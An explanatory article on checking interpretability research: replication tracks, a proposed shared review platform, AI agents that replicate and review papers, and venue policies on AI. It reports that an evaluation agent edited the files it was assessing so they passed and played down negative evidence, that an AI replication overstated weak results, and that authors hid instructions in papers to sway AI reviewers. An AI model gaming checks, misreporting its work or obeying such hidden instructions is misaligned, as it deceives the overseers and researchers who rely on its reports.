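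The track covers all of machine learning and accepts confirmations, partial replications and failures. Its call invites studies of papers published in top conferences and journals since 2025. A strict reading would exclude some of the interpretability findings that other researchers rely on most, such as the indirect object circuit, which dates from 2022, and Anthropic's rhyme experiment, which the company published on its own website. BlackboxNLP's call for "established" results had no such cutoff.

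MLRC's eight editions have shown that researchers will write replications if somebody publishes them. The announcement of the new track doesn't report how many replications failed or whether any authors corrected their papers afterwards. Authors may be more careful if they expect someone to check their work, and this could matter more than the replications themselves, but there seems to be no data on it yet.

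### Reviewing that doesn't stop at publication

A reviewer abstract describes what the reviewers knew when they accepted the paper, so later findings can make even a perfect one out of date. Wang and colleagues published the indirect object circuit in 2022. Papers published two years later showed how much the circuit's score depends on the ablation method, and that the circuit fails several strict tests.

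In their 2026 paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics, Lan and colleagues propose a permanent, shared platform for what researchers learn about a paper after it appears, including failed replications, extra control experiments, partial results and objections to a single graph. Much of this information already exists in forum comments, chat groups and private messages. They mention a LessWrong comment in which a researcher retested the indirect object circuit with a stricter method called causal scrubbing and found that it recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. People who read the 87% figure in the published paper are unlikely to find that comment.

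Researchers would store such results on the platform with the code that produced them, and others could continue abandoned work. The system would supplement peer review.

Guidelines would come from the same discussions. Anyone could create a page proposing a rule, such as "test activation patching on several kinds of prompt". Others would argue for or against it by linking to experiments, and contributors would revise the page as new evidence came in, like a Wikipedia article. Lan and colleagues give some starting points, including running every method on a random network and reporting results for randomly chosen examples instead of favorable ones.

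The third part of the proposal would let readers trace a claim to its evidence. Its links would point to the particular graph, experiment or assumption on which a claim depends, whereas a normal citation points to a whole paper. For example, a paper might claim that a model stores capital cities in its eighth layer, based on a patching experiment that assumes the patch didn't switch on a dormant pathway. If someone later showed that it did, the platform would lower its estimate of the claim's credibility and alert everyone who follows the claim.

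In the simplest version of such a calculation, a claim needs three independent assumptions to be true, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If new evidence lowers one of the three probabilities to 0.2, the result falls to about 0.16. But people would disagree about the probabilities and about which assumptions belong on the list. Lan and colleagues accept this and would let researchers keep different versions of the links. They describe the scores as suggestions for people to check.

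### Can guidelines work without becoming a checklist?

Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields to show that shared guidelines can work. In biology, a 2001 standard called MIAME lists the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. Microarray experiments measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. In medicine, researchers use the GRADE framework to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Lan and colleagues also cite a set of rules for writing reliable software for cars and aircraft.

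Interpretability could use both a reporting checklist like MIAME and an evidence rating like GRADE. The checklist could require authors to report the six choices in an ablation experiment, the token at which they measured a feature's effect, and the strength of each intervention. Several studies omitted such details, which caused trouble when other researchers tried to compare or repeat them. Researchers could probably agree on a checklist soon, since following it mostly means writing down what they did. For a rating, they would have to agree on how much a successful patch or a high faithfulness score should increase our confidence in an explanation, and they still disagree about that.

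The precedents show that other fields managed to agree on standards, but Lan and colleagues don't present evidence that those standards made research more reliable.

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is. For example, an author who randomizes every weight in a model and one who randomizes only the later layers can both tick the box for testing against a random network, although the second test is often much harder to pass. An author in a hurry will choose whichever test makes the result look better. Lan and colleagues therefore want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements, and want reviewers to treat them as one consideration among many.

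This is also their answer to people who fear that standards will discourage unusual work. They say researchers should remove any guideline that nobody can justify with evidence. That seems reasonable for a reporting rule, which adds a paragraph to a paper. It is less reassuring for a rule that requires a causal experiment, because an experiment that takes a month could still stop someone from publishing a useful observation.

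Low participation may be the greater danger. Lan and colleagues say that the platform depends on active users and that they haven't recruited any yet, though they hope to test interest through surveys and workshops. They would reward contributors with a public record of their reviews and partial results, like a programmer's GitHub profile. Such a record helps a researcher's career only if employers look at it, and they have little reason to until many researchers have one. LessWrong already lets anyone comment on interpretability work, yet many posts there get almost no comments.

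BlackboxNLP and MLRC have an easier task because they offer a publication, which employers already understand. Another option is to rely less on volunteers. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, which aims to carry out its own open-source replications of interpretability and safety research. Such an organization doesn't need many volunteers, but it can check only a few of the many new papers and has to choose which ones.

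## What changes when AI systems write and review the papers?

AI agents could replicate many more papers than an organization like Second Look Research can. An agent is a language model that runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next. Agents can also write papers, and somebody has to check those too. In 2026 agents replicated and wrote interpretability papers, and several journals and conferences changed their rules because of AI.

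### A journal with no human authors

Language models do all the research and writing for Mirror, an interpretability journal that the Machine Institute launched in 2026. According to the founders' statement of aims, reprinted in The Living Library's *Mirror*, many papers are about mechanistic interpretability, but behavioral and theoretical work is also welcome.

The founders argue that AI is already automating research on making models more capable, so interpretability will fall behind unless it is automated too. They also expect AI systems to read the papers. People have time only for the most important papers, but an AI system can read huge numbers of them, so even incremental and confirmatory results may be worth publishing. They want the papers to become training data for future AI researchers.

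Publishing small results could reduce the bias that comes from publishing only successes. But a wrong paper may do more harm when a model trains on it than when a person reads it, because the model can repeat the claim without any record of where it came from. Mirror's founders ask for "rigorous" research, but they don't say in their statement who or what judges the rigor. While planning the Alignment Journal, one of its organizers noticed Mirror and asked other researchers whether they were getting any value from it.

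### Running the code as well as reading the paper

Most AI reviewing tools read a paper's text and ignore its code. *The Story is Not the Science* describes an agent called MechEvalAgent that uses both. It checks three things:

- **Coherence:** whether the results support the claims, and whether the code does what the authors planned.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether an agent that can't see the report gets the same results. Another agent checks that the first one didn't make its results up.
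- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

The researchers tried it on 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. Ten were AI replications of published studies, ten were AI attempts at open-ended questions, and ten were code repositories written by people. Over 90% failed at least one check for reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one for coherence. Some failures were minor, since copying a block of code instead of reusing it could count as one. Others affected the conclusions:

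| Research | Problem | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| AI replication of the indirect object circuit | Concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, which kept −4.2% of the model's performance | Both, but the person gave only a general criticism |
| AI replication of a circuit for acronyms | Calculated a score on the first 20 examples without saying so | MechEvalAgent |
| AI study of unanswerable questions | Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation | MechEvalAgent; the person noted only a weak justification |
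| AI study of multilingual instructions | Presented a score from one translation task as if it covered the full task | The person |
| Human-written code for making a model forget a concept | Left out the code for two of the paper's experiments | Both |

Three of the paper's authors graded the projects, one person per project, using the same checklists as the agent. Their agreement with the agent was above 80%. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures they found, plus 51 they missed. When the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average, and the agent gave too many projects failing grades.

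The 80% includes all the checks that both the people and the agent passed. Together they reported 138 failures (67 + 20 + 51) and agreed on only 67 of them, or 49%. Some of the agent's 51 extra failures may be false alarms, because the agent ran three times and a project failed a check if it failed in any run. If an evaluator wrongly fails a sound project 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the project will wrongly fail at least one of three runs 14% of the time. The human graders rated the agent's judgments above 4.7 out of 5 for quality, but they rated only one of the runs.

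In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to make them pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access and monitored the files for changes. The agent also sometimes played down negative evidence when its instructions were unclear.

### Testing a claim without the paper

Rerunning an author's code can repeat the author's mistake. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent system for interpretability research, also called Mechanist, a harder task. They chose 16 recent papers and gave the system only the claim to test, without the paper or its code.

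Mechanist has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, verifying the results and deciding what to revise. It can use a database of about 13,000 studies and a library of 32 interpretability methods. The developers compared it with Claude Code (a general programming agent) and AI Scientist (an earlier automated research system). Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, graded the work.

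| What the graders assessed | Mechanist's score from the human experts |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |
| Carrying out the experiment | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

Human experts scored Mechanist about 9 to 13 percentage points above Claude Code and 31 to 38 above AI Scientist. The language models also put Mechanist first, but by smaller margins, perhaps because the human experts were better at spotting subtle mistakes in method. In one experiment, Claude Code used a different method from the one required. In another, it used a fixed strength for an intervention, while Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data.

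The percentages measure how well Mechanist did the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims were true. It averaged only 67.4% on safety papers, compared with 48.2% for Claude Code. Even so, the test suggests that agents can design their own reasonable experiments, which is more useful for replication than rerunning a script.

### Two of Mechanist's own discoveries

Mechanist also does original research. In one project, it told a model about someone's false belief, such as James's belief that the 2026 World Cup final was in Los Angeles, when it was in New Jersey. It then asked the model either where the final was or where James thought it was.

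In Pythia-1B, setting one attention head to zero cut accuracy on James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34. Zeroing three other heads cut accuracy on the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 but raised accuracy on James's belief to 1.00. Zeroing random heads had little effect, and the model's general ability to predict text barely changed. Wang, Fang and colleagues call the result a "mechanism theory of belief".

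A simpler explanation could also fit these numbers. Without the three heads, the model may repeat the place it has read in the prompt. That answer, "Los Angeles", is always right when the question is about James and usually wrong when it's about the world. The heads might control copying from the prompt, with no special role in belief. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone, such as one about a poster on James's wall, would help separate the two explanations. Removing random heads can't separate them, because both explanations predict that those heads don't matter.

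Another project shows why a reader might want the code. Mechanist trained a teacher model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only its safe answers, and trained a student model on those. The student gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions that included images, compared with 18.3% for a student trained on a normal teacher's answers. This would be serious for anyone who relies on filtering to make training data safe.

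The main text of the paper says the teacher is Qwen3.5-9B, while the appendix says it is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The appendix also gives two sizes for the student's training set, 2,321 and 2,380 examples. The teacher's identity matters because the teacher and student start from the same base model in the standard version of this experiment. A careful reader can spot the contradiction, but would need the code and records to find out which model the system used.

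### AI reviews at the big conferences

The largest trial of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26, a general AI conference. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review, without a score or a recommendation to accept or reject. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper and took under 24 hours altogether.

In 5,834 survey responses summarized by the Alignment Journal, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. The AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more than human reviews did, and respondents often complained that they judged a paper's importance badly. Nearly half of the reviewers thought the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, and a similar share thought it had missed problems that people would catch. Only 13.8% of reviewers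 changed their evaluation because of the AI review.

A survey measures whether people find a review convincing, much as plausibility measures whether they find an explanation convincing. The AAAI team also ran a test with known answers. They used a language model to insert errors into 120 accepted papers, producing 783 altered versions, and counted how often a reviewing system identified the error. The conference's system identified it 21 percentage points more often than a single prompt to a language model did. This is good evidence that the system can find mistakes in a text, but the test didn't cover mistakes that appear only in the code.

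AI can also help people write better reviews. At ICLR 2025, another large conference, an AI agent privately sent reviewers suggestions about their vague or mistaken comments. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

ICML 2026 let authors and reviewers choose between two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. About 40% of reviewers strongly preferred the ban and about 30% the looser rule. A ban is hard to enforce because a reviewer can paste a paper into a chatbot without anyone knowing.

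### The Alignment Journal's policy

The Alignment Journal's organizers think preventing reviewers from using AI is impractical and probably undesirable. The journal's tentative policy, published before launch, allows authors, reviewers and editors to use AI tools but holds them responsible for what they submit, so repeating a chatbot's error is as serious as repeating a false claim heard from a colleague. Reviewers must also tick a box to disclose AI use, and everyone in the review discussion can see this disclosure.

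The journal itself planned to use AI to suggest reviewers from neighboring fields, where an editor may know nobody, and to look for errors that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. At first only the editor would see these errors. If the system proved accurate, it could return a paper to its authors automatically, and they could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problems.

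Reviewers might receive a commercial AI review, which costs about $30, but only after submitting their own first report, so that it couldn't influence their initial judgment. This seems sensible for interpretability papers, where a reviewer who reads a confident AI summary first may never think of a rival explanation.

### Limits on papers and interviews with authors

General venues have responded mainly to the number of papers. The preprint server arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and a record 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

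The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. An independent researcher can't do that. Avasthi (2026) adds that rejected submissions count towards the limit, and objects that arXiv is letting its volunteer moderators' time determine how much science enters the record. The limit could be especially awkward for replications. Someone who uses agents to check ten interpretability papers in a month can post only two separate reports, however careful they are, and may have to combine the rest or publish them elsewhere.

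The journal TMLR is more concerned with whether authors understand their own papers. In September, Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, described inviting authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for rejection. Most of the authors couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work, according to TMLR. These papers already looked bad, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

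TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announced three changes for January 2027. Every author will have to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits into their wider research. Some authors will have to pass an interview before their paper goes to reviewers. The journal will also expect more ambitious projects. For example, it suggests that interpretability researchers build tools that let readers use the findings themselves.

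An automated system called greCAPTCHA, which Shah also helped develop, will conduct the interviews. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 31 researchers, asking them about papers they had written and papers they hadn't. It reached an AUC of 0.90, so about 90% of the time, a randomly chosen paper by the interviewee would score higher than a randomly chosen one by someone else.

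The interview could stop people from submitting papers they haven't read, but a person can understand a paper that is wrong, and the bank analyst with the mistaken income rule would pass easily.

The demand for ambition may hurt replications, including those for the NeurIPS reproducibility track, which go through TMLR first. Under its new rules, TMLR will treat research that takes only a few generic prompts to an agent as a class project, too slight to publish. As agents improve, a few such prompts may be all it takes to produce a useful check of a published circuit.

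### Cheap checks and convincing mistakes

The case for automated checking is strongest where researchers know what to test but rarely have time. People in the MechEvalAgent study often needed more than 3.35 hours to evaluate a human-written repository, while an agent took about one hour. At those rates, checking the 93 papers accepted by the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop would take an agent about 93 hours and people more than 300. An agent could also rerun an analysis on random networks or score a circuit under several kinds of ablation, which would leave researchers little excuse for omitting these tests.

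Finding a wrong interpretation is harder than rerunning an analysis, which will confirm the numbers even if a different explanation fits them just as well. To find the mistake, an agent has to think of a new test. Mechanist's results suggest that agents can sometimes design such tests, but experimental design was its lowest score. MechEvalAgent's developers recommend leaving judgments about a paper's contribution and framing to people, who are still better at them.

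As AI writing improves, editors will have fewer outward signs of whether anyone tested the sensible explanation in a polished paper. The Alignment Journal's organizers planned to use AI detectors as a hint to editors, because obviously AI-generated text tends to be low quality for now. They expect this relationship to reverse once AI writes better than people can.

Authors will also adapt to the checks. *The Story is Not the Science* notes that some have already hidden instructions in their papers to get better scores from AI reviewers. Honest authors respond to incentives too. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even a tool that only tells reviewers which checks a paper passed will encourage more papers of the kind that pass. If an agent rewards circuits with high faithfulness scores, researchers will produce more of those, even though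 the worse circuit sometimes scores higher. The article argues that journals should treat the choice of checks as a policy decision that affects what researchers do, not that they should wait for a check nobody can game.

The most worrying case in these studies may be the AI replication of the indirect object circuit, which reported strong support from a score of −4.2%. The researchers suspect that the agent reproduced the published conclusion from its training data. If so, agents may be least reliable when checking famous results, because their training data already contains the expected answer. Mirror plans to supply training data for future AI researchers, which could extend this problem to its own papers unless those agents are also trained on which findings failed when checked.
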